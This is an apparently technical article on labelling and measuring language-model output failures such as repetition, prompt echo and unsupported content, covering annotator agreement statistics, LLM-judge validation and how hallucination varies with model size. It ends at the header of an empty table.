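If annotators have to choose one label per output, the order of the labels can decide the result. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured this on 1,546 wrong answers to mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 5 looked separately for evidence of each type of reasoning failure, and a program then assigned the first type that had any. Claude found evidence for more than one type in 50.1% of the answers. Nearly all of these combined "collapse", where a model notices part of the problem and then drops or misuses it, with "drift", where a later mistake spoils a solution that began well.

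Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on the order of the tests. The lower figure includes only answers with evidence of collapse alone, while the higher one includes every answer with evidence of collapse. Native speakers who checked a sample often disagreed with Claude about which answers showed collapse, but the order would affect the totals even if every label were right. Beesetty recommends reporting how often labels occur together and rerunning the classification in a different order.

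The simplest solution is to allow several labels. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), annotators could assign one or more failure types to each failed attempt to fix a software bug. Under some guidelines for translation errors, such as those in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), annotators instead break ties between equally severe errors by choosing the first matching category in a fixed list. This makes annotation quicker, but the total for each category then depends on the order of the list.

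A fixed order of questions is still useful, as long as annotators continue after a "yes". They then all read the output in the same way, and they can use early questions to remove text that would complicate later ones.

Annotators should record severity separately from the error type, because the same type of error can be trivial or disastrous. Freitag and colleagues used "major" for real errors, "minor" for small imperfections and "neutral" for matters of taste. They dropped a "critical" level because they expected annotators to find it too subjective. A minor error usually counts for 1 penalty point, a major one for 5 and a Non-translation for 25. They tested weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it kept the ranking of systems stable while still separating good systems from bad ones.

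The counting rule is especially important for loops. Under the guidelines in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024), annotators log every error separately, up to five per segment, even when a sentence contains several of the same category. Without that limit, a phrase repeated 200 times could outweigh all the other errors in a study. It is simpler to count each loop once and record where it starts.

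### A scheme with six labels

The scheme below covers the failures in the ferry example. Annotators can give an output any number of labels, and they use a comment to describe anything the labels don't cover.

| Label | Example | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "High winds stopped the ferry. High winds stopped the ferry." | Ten similar sentences that each report a different symptom |
| Over-generation | A correct summary, then an invented note about a bridge in Cardiff | A summary with two sentences instead of one (other instruction-ignoring) |
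| Prompt echo | "Summarise the note in one sentence." | A sentence that the prompt asked the model to quote |
| Demonstration copying | The summary of the note about Cork's library | The label "Sports", used in a demonstration but also right for the new article |
| Other instruction-ignoring | A French translation of the note | A clumsy summary that meets every requirement |
| Unsupported content | "300 passengers waited in the terminal." | "The ferry sailed again in the afternoon." |

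Annotators answer six questions in this order:

1. Does the output repeat a phrase or statement without adding anything? If so, mark everything from the second copy onwards as repetition and ignore it in later questions.
2. Does the output continue with new material after the task is complete? If so, mark that material as over-generation and ignore it too.
3. Does the remaining text repeat the prompt's wording when nothing asked for it?
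4. Does it reuse an answer or a fact from a demonstration?
5. Does it do a different task or break a stated requirement in a way that the first four answers do not explain?
6. Does it make any claim that the source does not support?

Questions 1 and 2 come first because they reduce the text that needs checking. Annotators don't have to verify the invented note about Cardiff, and the repeated "Volans" entries in the constellation list count as one soft loop instead of 40 further false claims. Nearly every loop also breaks an instruction to write one sentence, so the exception in question 5 prevents double counting. The total for ignored instructions also includes prompt echoes, and an output with both labels counts once.

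Two levels of severity are enough for most purposes. A failure is minor if the reader can ignore the marked text and use the rest, and major if it could mislead the reader or leaves no usable answer. A loop is minor if it follows a complete summary and major if it replaces one. Calling the ferry "popular" is minor, but giving the wrong sailing time is major. A program can record parsing failures and whether the output reached the token limit, so annotators don't need to label these.

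### A loop on an invented fact

Suppose the model answers the ferry prompt as follows and continues to the token limit:

> High winds stopped the Dover–Calais ferry on Tuesday morning and left 300 passengers waiting and left 300 passengers waiting and left 300 passengers waiting…

The answer to question 1 is yes, and the repetition starts at the second "and left 300 passengers waiting". Without the repeated text, the output is a single sentence that answers the request, so the answers to questions 2 to 5 are no. The answer to question 6 is yes, because the note does not mention passengers. The output gets two labels, repetition and unsupported content. The repetition is minor because the reader can delete it, but the invented passenger count is major.

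Ignoring the copies also keeps repetition from inflating the claim-level rate. The note supports six of the sentence's seven claims, so 1 of 7 (14%) is unsupported. If the loop ran to 94 copies and the annotator counted each one, the rate would be 94 of 100. Doubling the token limit would raise it further, although the model would have invented nothing new.

Other schemes would record this output differently. SCARECROW allows overlapping spans for the repetition and the invented number. Seo and colleagues' scheme has no label for repetition, so it would record only an invalid generation. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) sorts the facts in an output into correct, repeated and hallucinated, which makes repetition and invention alternatives.

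The choice matters most in the totals. Take an invented batch of 100 outputs, of which 60 have no failure.

| Labels on the output | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Unsupported content only | 12 |
| Repetition only | 6 |
| Repetition and unsupported content | 10 |
| Demonstration copying and unsupported content | 3 |
| Prompt echo only | 4 |
| Over-generation only | 3 |
| Other instruction-ignoring only | 2 |

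The next table compares three ways of counting these 40 failed outputs. In the last two columns, each output gets only the first label that applies, with unsupported content checked last in one column and first in the other.

| Label | All labels | One label, unsupported content last | One label, unsupported content first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| Repetition | 16 | 16 | 6 |
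| Prompt echo | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Demonstration copying | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Over-generation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other instruction-ignoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total labels | 53 | 40 | 40 |

Repetition looks like the main problem when unsupported content comes last in the order of categories. When it comes first, unsupported content appears about four times as common as repetition, and demonstration copying no longer appears in the results.

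Forcing a single label can also make a successful fix look harmful. Suppose a repetition penalty stops all 16 loops but the model still invents the same facts. If unsupported content comes last in the order, its count rises from 12 to 22, and the penalty appears to have caused ten new hallucinations. When annotators can apply every label that fits, repetition falls from 16 to 0 and unsupported content stays at 25.

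## Checking annotators and automatic judges

Totals from an annotation study mean little if a second person would have labelled the same outputs differently. Evaluators therefore measure how well two annotators' labels agree before the annotators discuss their differences. They also need to measure how well an LLM judge, a language model that applies the labels in place of a person, agrees with human annotators.

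### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that got the same label from both annotators. It is easy to understand, but two people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, at the rates they actually used. Kappa suits two annotators who have both labelled every output.

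Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped outputs. It can also treat "minor" against "major" as a smaller disagreement than "none" against "major", which makes it the best choice for severity ratings.

Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes-or-no label that annotators apply at an average rate of p, AC1's estimate is 2p(1 − p). This estimate shrinks as the label becomes rare, whereas kappa's approaches 1. AC1 is meant for rare labels, where kappa can be low even though the annotators nearly always agree.

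Span overlap F1 measures how closely two annotators agree on which words to mark. It is twice the number of words both marked, divided by the sum of the numbers each marked. The same formula applied to whole outputs gives positive agreement, which is how often one annotator applies a label when the other does.

### When the label is rare

Suppose two annotators check 200 outputs for prompt echoes.

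| | Second annotator: echo | Second annotator: no echo |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: echo | 3 | 3 |
| First annotator: no echo | 3 | 191 |

They agree on 194 outputs, or 97%. Each used the label on 3% of outputs, so chance agreement is 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942, and kappa is 0.028 ÷ 0.058 = 0.48. Under AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058, so the coefficient is 0.97. Positive agreement is 2 × 3 ÷ (6 + 6) = 50%.

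The next table compares this case with one where the label is common. The annotators again disagree about six outputs, but they agree on marking 97 and on leaving the other 97 unmarked.

| Measure | Rare label | Common label |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 97% |

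AC1 is slightly higher for the rare label, even though each annotator saw only half of the echoes the other saw. AC1 mostly reflects the 191 outputs in which neither saw an echo. The disagreement doesn't show in the echo rate either, since both annotators would report 3%.

The four counts for each label are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every other figure from them. Kappa and positive agreement should appear next to them. Percent agreement and AC1 can be added, but neither should be the only figure reported for a rare label. The counts also show how little evidence there is. If the second annotator had marked one more of the echoes the first annotator marked, kappa would have been 0.60.

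In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) report several cases of high agreement but much lower kappa when language models labelled ChatGPT conversations. For repetition, agreement was 95% and kappa was 0.44. For a tag that marks when the AI asks for feedback, agreement rounded to 100% but kappa was 0.09. Pooling labels can hide a low kappa on an individual label. The pooled kappa across types of failure was 0.81, but the kappa for "drift", where a conversation loses its original goal, was 0.32.

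Positive agreement misleads in the opposite case, when nearly every output has the label. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hallucinations from a model's internal signals. On one Arabic dataset, a classifier for Phi-4-mini reached an F1 score of 97.8%, which is its positive agreement with the reference labels. But it ranked a hallucinated answer above a sound one only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Flagging every answer would give the same F1 score if about 96% of them were hallucinated. Negative agreement, which applies the same formula to the outputs without the label, would reveal this problem.

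### Why annotators disagree about spans

Suppose a summary of the ferry note says that high winds "left 300 passengers waiting in the terminal". One annotator marks "300 passengers" and the other marks all seven words. Both agree that the summary contains unsupported content, but their span overlap F1 is only 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 7) = 0.44. Intersection over union, which divides the number of words both marked by the number either marked, gives 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29. A measure that requires identical boundaries gives zero.

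Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENOKI* that annotators often mark a phrase containing the error instead of just the error. One summary in RAGTruth stated that Waze, a traffic app, was the leading cause of felonious deaths among police officers. The source said this about ambush attacks, so only the word "Waze" was wrong, but the reference label covers the whole 118-character sentence. A detector that marked exactly "Waze" would get an intersection over union of 0.03.

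Their alternative, Span Coverage F1, accepts any predicted span that lies inside a human one. "Waze" receives full credit, but so would "officers", and a prediction one word wider than the human span receives none. The measure therefore favours detectors that mark short spans, as theirs does. It is also unsuitable for comparing two annotators, because neither person's spans are the reference.

In one dataset of long answers, two annotators gave the same label to about 80% of characters, with a kappa of 0.58. Automatic labels matched the final human labels well for sentences (F1 of 0.87) but much less well for spans (F1 of 0.57).

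Even with clear instructions, annotators who agree that an answer contains an error can mark different parts of it. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark only the characters that would have to change to make an answer about an image correct. When a model wrote in French that a black sheep was grazing, all three annotators marked this as an invention, but one selected 90 characters in four pieces, another selected 111 in two pieces, and the third selected the entire answer of 168. It is therefore safer to calculate failure rates from sentences or claims and to use spans only to show where the errors are.

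### One label for a whole summary

Labels for whole outputs avoid arguments about boundaries, but annotators may not apply them strictly. Under the usual rule, a summary is unfaithful if even one sentence lacks support. *Averaging Bias* tests whether people follow this rule on four sets of summaries, where each summary has only one label. Five open models judged every sentence. The study then combined their judgements both by the strict rule and by averaging, which gives a summary with one unsupported sentence in three a score of 0.67. The average correlated better with the human labels in 16 of 20 comparisons.

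The models' mistakes could have caused this, because a single false alarm changes the result under the strict rule but only shifts the average. To check, the researchers had a person label 492 sentences and calculated that the models' error rates were too low to explain the pattern. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset.

A manual check gives more direct evidence. A reviewer examined 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. In one of the four datasets, 40% of the summaries labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models had flagged.

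Evaluators can avoid this bias by having annotators label each sentence or claim, then applying the strict rule with a program. Otherwise, an LLM judge may agree well with people simply because it misses the same isolated errors.

### How task design raises agreement

Some studies report far higher agreement. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators decided whether answers from 17 models were hallucinated, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. The annotators had a verified answer and supporting evidence for each question, so they did not have to find the correct answer themselves. In the shared task's other dataset, kappa was 0.92 for the yes-or-no label, 0.86 for broad types of hallucination and 0.80 for finer types.

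*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier in another way. A language model inserted one error into a correct answer or summary, and annotators compared the edited copy with the original. They chose one of three error types or rejected the edit as faulty. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. Annotators could locate the error from the difference between the two texts, and a usable edit contained exactly one error. Someone reading a real few-shot output does not know whether it contains errors, how many there are, or where they are.

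Mickus and colleagues' study isolates the effect of the sample, because the same group of annotators labelled all of it. Agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was measured with a version of alpha that treats both labels as equally likely. Alpha was 0.41 for randomly chosen model outputs and 0.57 for answers in which people had planted an error, which means annotators agreed about 71% and 79% of the time. When all annotators had found an error, agreement on its type was 0.43 for the random outputs and 0.63 for the planted errors.

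Agreement therefore depends on the sample as much as on the annotators, so an evaluator has to measure it on a random sample of the study's own outputs instead of taking a figure from a published dataset. The evaluator can still reuse the annotation design. Annotators are more likely to agree if they get a reference answer, the relevant evidence and one claim at a time.

### Validating an LLM judge

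To validate a judge, people label a sample of the same outputs without seeing its labels. The sample should be stratified, with a set number of outputs from each group of interest. For a rare failure, the outputs should also be grouped by the judge's label. If 3% of outputs are echoes, a random sample of 180 would contain only about five.

Alansari and colleagues used this approach to check GPT-4o, which had compared answers from six models with reference answers on three datasets. They sampled five answers for each combination of dataset, model and GPT-4o label, for a total of 180. An expert who saw only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them (95% range 86.7% to 95.0%). Kappa and AC1 were both 0.82.

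They balanced the sample themselves, with 90 answers for each GPT-4o label, and in a balanced sample the two statistics nearly always match. The match is therefore little evidence for their view that an uneven mix of labels has not distorted the result. The 91.1% also applies only to this balanced mix, and could be higher or lower in the full set of answers, where hallucinations were more common. A second annotator would have helped to show how many of the 16 disagreements were human mistakes.

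Agreement between two automatic judges can't replace human labels. In Potts and Sudhof's study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read whole conversations and classified any failure as visible or invisible to the user, with a kappa of 0.62. Kappa rose to 0.84 when both instead read the same short report, which listed signals such as "factual error" that three models had found in the conversation. A shared report removes disagreements about what happened, but it can lead both judges to the same wrong label. Kappa for the "factual error" signal was only 0.49.

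Judges also have to identify the right failure. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) collected 297 faulty outputs and described what was wrong with each in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*. They asked models to name the most important problem, given the task, the reference answer and the output. GPT-4o named the same problem as the annotator in 66% of cases, Qwen-2.5-32B in 69% and Qwen-2.5-1.5B in 31%. Newer models may do better, but the test was easier than real annotation in one respect, because it excluded outputs with several problems. It also contained no good outputs, so it doesn't measure how often a judge reports a problem in a good output.

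A validation result may not hold for new data. In *Halluscoring 2026*, the system that did best on unseen questions rated a hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a sound one 94% of the time during development, but 77% of the time in the final test. The test contained only questions designed to provoke hallucinations, while the development data was mixed. Evaluators should repeat the human check whenever the task, the model under test or the judge's prompt changes.

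### Biases that affect these failures

LLM judges that rate overall quality tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in which a language model compares answers, added a correction for length. The bias is a particular problem when measuring these failures because over-generation and unsupported additions both make an output longer. Asking the judge a separate question about each type of failure reduces the effect of its general preferences on the ratings.

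Judging one sentence at a time can have the opposite effect. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, it flags 5% of faithful one-sentence summaries but 34% of faithful eight-sentence ones (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Comparing the judge's errors on short and long outputs in the human sample would reveal either problem.

A judge may also miss an error that it would make itself. A model that would write that Calais is in Belgium will probably accept the claim in another model's summary. Judges may be too lenient with their own outputs for the same reason, although this is hard to prove. In Mickus and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 found fewer hallucinations in its own answers than in those of four other models. But it had 27 billion parameters and the others had 8 billion, so its answers may have contained fewer hallucinations. Its labels matched at least one annotator's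 for 54% of its own answers and for 46% to 57% of each other model's answers, so it was not clearly worse at judging its own.

The same doubt applies to the progress that Potts and Sudhof report. Opus 4.6 found failures in 41.7% of a sample of older ChatGPT conversations, but in fewer than 10% when newer models, including Opus 4.6 itself, answered the same requests. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 could judge the older models reliably because it was much more capable. It lacks that advantage over the newer models, so missed errors may account for part of the drop.

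Using a judge from a different model family helps, as does giving it the source or a reference answer. In the general-knowledge part of *Halluscoring 2026*, systems had to detect hallucinations and then pick the right answer from six options. The participants' average score was 68 out of 100 when systems were given the options only for the second step, and 79 when they were given them for both.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

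If the human sample shows how often the judge misses real failures and how often it flags good outputs, an evaluator can correct the failure rate it reports:

> true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge misses 20% of failures, wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, and reports a failure rate of 12%. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 9.3%. The table shows what the same judge would report for other true rates.

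| True failure rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

The judge overestimates low failure rates and underestimates high ones, which makes models look more alike than they are. A model that fails five times as often as another (10% against 2%) appears to fail only about twice as often. The judge's error rates can also differ between models. If it misses 50% of its own model's failures instead of 20%, a true failure rate of 20% is measured as 14%.

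The accuracy of the correction depends on the human sample. If the 5% false-alarm rate comes from five flags among 100 good outputs, its 95% range is about 1.6% to 11.3%. The corrected rate of 9.3% could then be anywhere from 1% to 13%, even if the miss rate is exactly right. Checking many good outputs is therefore important when failures are rare.

Chirkova and colleagues used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge whether each description matched the annotator's, so the formula also applies to their results. In a check of 50 cases, strong commercial models were right about 85% to 90% of the time. If Claude accepted 12% of the descriptions that didn't match and rejected 12% of those that did, the formula would correct GPT-4o's score from 66% to 71%.

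A sample stratified by the judge's labels needs a different calculation, because it does not give the miss rate and the false-alarm rate directly. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 1,000 outputs for demonstration copying. People check all 60 and confirm 24, then check 200 of the other 940 and find two more. The estimated total is

> 24 + 940 × 2 ÷ 200 = 33.4

The corrected rate is 3.3%, compared with the judge's 6%. Dividing the 26 confirmed cases by the 260 outputs checked would give 10%, which is too high because flagged outputs are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The corrected rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 2.5% to 5.8%, because the sample included only two cases that the judge missed.

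### When a string test beats a judge

A program is the better choice for failures with exact definitions, such as verbatim loops and echoes, labels not on the allowed list, and broken word limits. It gives the same result every time and can check every output for almost no money. One output in Chirkova and colleagues' collection repeated the same link over and over. GPT-4o's response mentioned duplicate links, but Qwen-2.5-7B's mentioned only that the links were not the expected ones. A test for repeated endings would have found the loop without interpreting the output.

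A string test's advantage over a judge is greatest when a failure is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 outputs are echoes. A judge that finds 45 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other outputs produces 199 false alarms and gives a rate of 2.4%. A string test that finds only 40 echoes but produces no false alarms gives 0.4%, much closer to the true 0.5%.

The ten echoes the string test misses may be paraphrases, which a judge is more likely to recognise. The evaluator can run the judge on the outputs that passed the string test and have a person read the ones it flags.

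## How the failures change with model size

In one group of older models, the larger ones repeated themselves less but invented more facts. This matters when comparing small models with large ones, because a string test can easily count repetition, while finding invented facts takes a person or a judge model. Newer models follow this pattern only in part, and larger models usually invent less when the prompt supplies the facts.

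### Asking for more facts than exist

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) designed the tasks in *From Loops to Oops* to make models run out of knowledge. Each of their 95 trivia prompts asked for 25 items, such as the colours in the Olympic rings, but none had more than 15 correct answers. Another 100 list prompts came from questions about Wikipedia topics. The researchers then replaced the subjects of those questions with made-up names, such as one for a nonexistent manga artist. The models also wrote biographies of 125 people, from the famous to the obscure.

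Each fact counted as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared, and as repeated after that. When asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model named the eight planets, then five smaller bodies such as Pluto and Vesta, and then repeated some of the smaller bodies to fill the remaining 12 places. That makes 8 correct, 5 hallucinated and 12 repeated facts.

The main comparison used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same way. The researchers also tested OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They mostly used greedy decoding and gave no demonstrations.

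### From repetition to invention

Larger Pythia models named more correct facts and repeated fewer, but they also hallucinated more. The same happened with trivia prompts that left out the number 25, so that a model could stop whenever it ran out of answers. From the smaller to the larger models, repeated facts fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while hallucinated facts rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

The prompts about invented subjects have no correct answers, so the best response is to decline, which none of the Pythia models did. Hallucinated facts made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than one billion parameters and over 30% of those from larger models. The share of repeated facts was lower in the larger models.

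Longer training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself. Later checkpoints repeated less, and produced more of both correct and hallucinated facts.

Instruction-tuned models also repeated less and hallucinated more than their base versions, with one partial exception. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B gave fewer facts of every kind, including hallucinated ones, because it often ended the list early or changed the topic. But the share of its facts that were hallucinated was slightly higher than the base model's.

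The biography results were less certain. Larger Pythia models stated more facts about obscure people and got more of them wrong, whereas Min and colleagues, who developed the method for checking these biographies, had found that larger models in a family were generally more precise.

### The order within one output

Failures also tend to come in a fixed order within a single list. Pythia-12B almost always gave correct facts first, then hallucinated ones, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues measured this by checking whether the labels of each pair of neighbouring facts kept to that order. The planet list gets the maximum score of 1, while the same 25 labels in random order would average 0.67. For every combination of model and dataset tested, the order was very unlikely to be due to chance.

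Part of the order is unavoidable, though. A repeat can only follow a first mention, and once a model has named all eight planets, any further answer must be wrong or a repeat.

Chakrabarti (2026) found in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that errors also become more common towards the end of ordinary long answers. The table shows results for three Qwen3 models on one benchmark of factual questions. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

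| Model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model's error rate grows fastest in relative terms over the course of an answer, partly because it starts so low. Even at the end of its answers, it makes fewer unsupported claims than the smallest model makes at the start. The table therefore doesn't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable.

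An unsupported claim also makes the next claim more likely to be unsupported, especially in larger models. In the smallest model, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time after a supported claim and about 80% of the time after an unsupported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and about 50%. Comparing a short answer from one model with a long answer from another can therefore be misleading.

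### Sampling and demonstrations of when to stop

At higher temperatures, Pythia-12B repeated fewer facts but hallucinated more. It also produced fewer correct facts, perhaps because sampling sometimes skipped answers that greedy decoding would have picked. Raising p in top-p sampling had the same effect. An evaluator who uses sampling to reduce repetition should therefore count hallucinations again.

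A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, sampled 150 answers to each of 200 questions from ten base models with up to 32 billion parameters. For many questions, the same model gave both correct and incorrect answers.

Ivgi and colleagues also used few-shot prompts to show base models how to stop. In each of three demonstrations, a request for 25 items was followed by only the true answers and then a new list. The first demonstration listed just the two moons of Mars.

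The demonstrations had little effect on Pythia and OLMo, which still hallucinated more than seven facts per list on average. Llama 2 and Llama 3 often ended a list early and started a new one, as in the demonstrations, in some cases leaving an average of 20 of the 25 places empty. They did not learn which of their facts were wrong, however, and the share of hallucinated facts still rose with model size.

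Instruction-tuned models were instead told to list only facts they were sure of and then stop. Nearly all of them hallucinated more with this instruction than without it.

### Invented subjects in newer models

Most of the models in that study were base models, and all are now old. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a closer guide to current behaviour. It tests instruction-tuned models on more than 60,000 nonexistent terms, events and other names. A program made these by recombining parts of real names, as in "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that occurred in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. A response counts as a hallucination unless the model abstains.

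The table shows results for two model families on smaller subsets of the benchmark. The averages cover four kinds of question (existence, meaning, date and place) for both terms and named entities.

| Model | Average hallucination rate | When asked where an invented entity is or took place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 16% |
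| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 36% |

Larger Qwen3 models hallucinated less, up to 14 billion parameters, whereas larger Pythia models hallucinated more. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model hallucinated more than the 14-billion-parameter one, and the larger Llama model hallucinated more than the smaller one.

Size also matters less than model family. Gemma 3 12B averaged 71%, about ten times the rate of the similarly sized Qwen3-14B, so differences in training probably affect the rate more than the number of parameters does.

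The wording of the question also makes a large difference. Qwen3-32B hallucinated in 8% of cases when asked whether an invented entity existed, but in 43% when asked where it was, which implies that it exists. Similarly, few-shot prompts usually imply that the question has an answer, because every demonstration has one.

A low hallucination rate can mean that a model abstains too readily. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. A manual check of 64 abstentions also found that 17% contained false information about something related.

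Size helps more when general knowledge is enough to show that a request is impossible. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests, most of which no correct code could satisfy. Some asked for mathematically impossible algorithms, and others named software packages or features that do not exist. The table shows how often models wrote code or made unfounded claims.

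| Model size | Impossible tasks | Nonexistent packages and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

A model can often work out that an algorithm is impossible, but it has to know which package names exist, because a made-up name may look just like a real one. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 matching requests that had a solution, so they did not avoid making things up by refusing everything.

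### Knowing more and guessing more

When a question comes with no source, the number of wrong answers depends on what the model knows and on what it does when it does not know:

> share of wrong answers = share of questions not answered correctly × share of those with a wrong answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) measured both parts in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 difficult questions, telling models to answer only if they were confident. The second part, which they call the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right. The model declines the others or answers them only partly correctly.

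The Gemini figures in the table come from a later article, *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. The last column is calculated with the formula.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% |

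Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the fewest correct answers but also the fewest wrong ones, because it usually declined to answer when it lacked the knowledge. Gemini had the highest hallucination rate but gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, because it answered more questions correctly. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, accuracy in this test correlates strongly with model size but the hallucination rate does not.

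Longer reasoning mainly changes whether a model answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating on some questions of a factual benchmark when it reasoned for longer. In 93% of those cases, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

The errors that remain in larger models can be harder to spot, because a single wrong date in a response about the right person is easier to miss than a response about the wrong person. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger commercial ones. The smaller models got the subject wrong 55% of the time and the larger ones 12%, but errors of detail fell much less. Responses with two or three hallucinated facts fell from 53% to 19%, though about 40% of the larger models' responses still contained one.

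### Fidelity to a given source

When the prompt contains the facts, larger models are generally better at reading them and restating them accurately. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn short lists of facts into sentences in four languages. A language model, Kimi K3, rated each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts.

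| Model group | English | Upper Sorbian | Outputs with unsupported information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.70 | 1.43 | 3.6–12.8% |
| Medium | 4.94 | 4.29 | 1.3–2.4% |
| Large | 4.97 | 4.85 | 0.6–0.7% |

The range in the last column depends on whether a model treated the facts as true, altered or fictional. Much of the gap in the ratings comes from Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The ratings also count an output as unfaithful if it is in the wrong language or just copies the list. These were the most common errors in the small models, so their low scores partly reflect ignored instructions. But the last column shows that unsupported information also fell with model size.

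The large models scored almost the same on facts about fictional subjects (4.92) as on real facts (4.94), which is the clearest contrast with *PhantomBench*. A large model may invent a location for a festival that does not exist, but it will usually repeat the location correctly if the prompt gives one. Fidelity to the prompt can therefore improve with size even while answers from memory get worse.

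A model that has memorized more facts may in principle use them in place of what the source says. When the list gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. Across all nine models, however, altering the facts lowered the faithfulness score by only 0.05 points. The drop was 0.18 with a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, but that judge's scores agreed less well with human ratings.

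In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when 39 models used documents to answer questions in German. They measured faithfulness as the share of an answer's claims that the document supports.

| Model size | Average faithfulness | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.20–0.81 |
| 20 to 70 billion | 0.76 | Not reported |
| More than 70 billion | 0.81 | 0.77–0.83 |

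The best small model, Phi-4, did as well as the average large one, while Smollm2 1.7B had the lowest score. Size is therefore a poor predictor of how faithful a particular small model will be. The scores are also rough, because the language model that judged the answers often rejected correct paraphrases and inferences.

### Invented software packages

Software package names are a useful test of hallucination in newer models because a program can check whether each name exists. Invented names are also a security risk, since an attacker can register one and wait for someone to install the package.

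Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each and checked the names they produced against the official Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions were invented. In an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, which used the same prompts, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. (Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of up to 6.10%, partly because they counted some correct import names as inventions.)

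The ranking of the models depends on which responses are in the rate's denominator. The last column of the table is calculated from the refusals and the rate for all responses.

| Model | Refused or gave no usable code | Invented, share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | The same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
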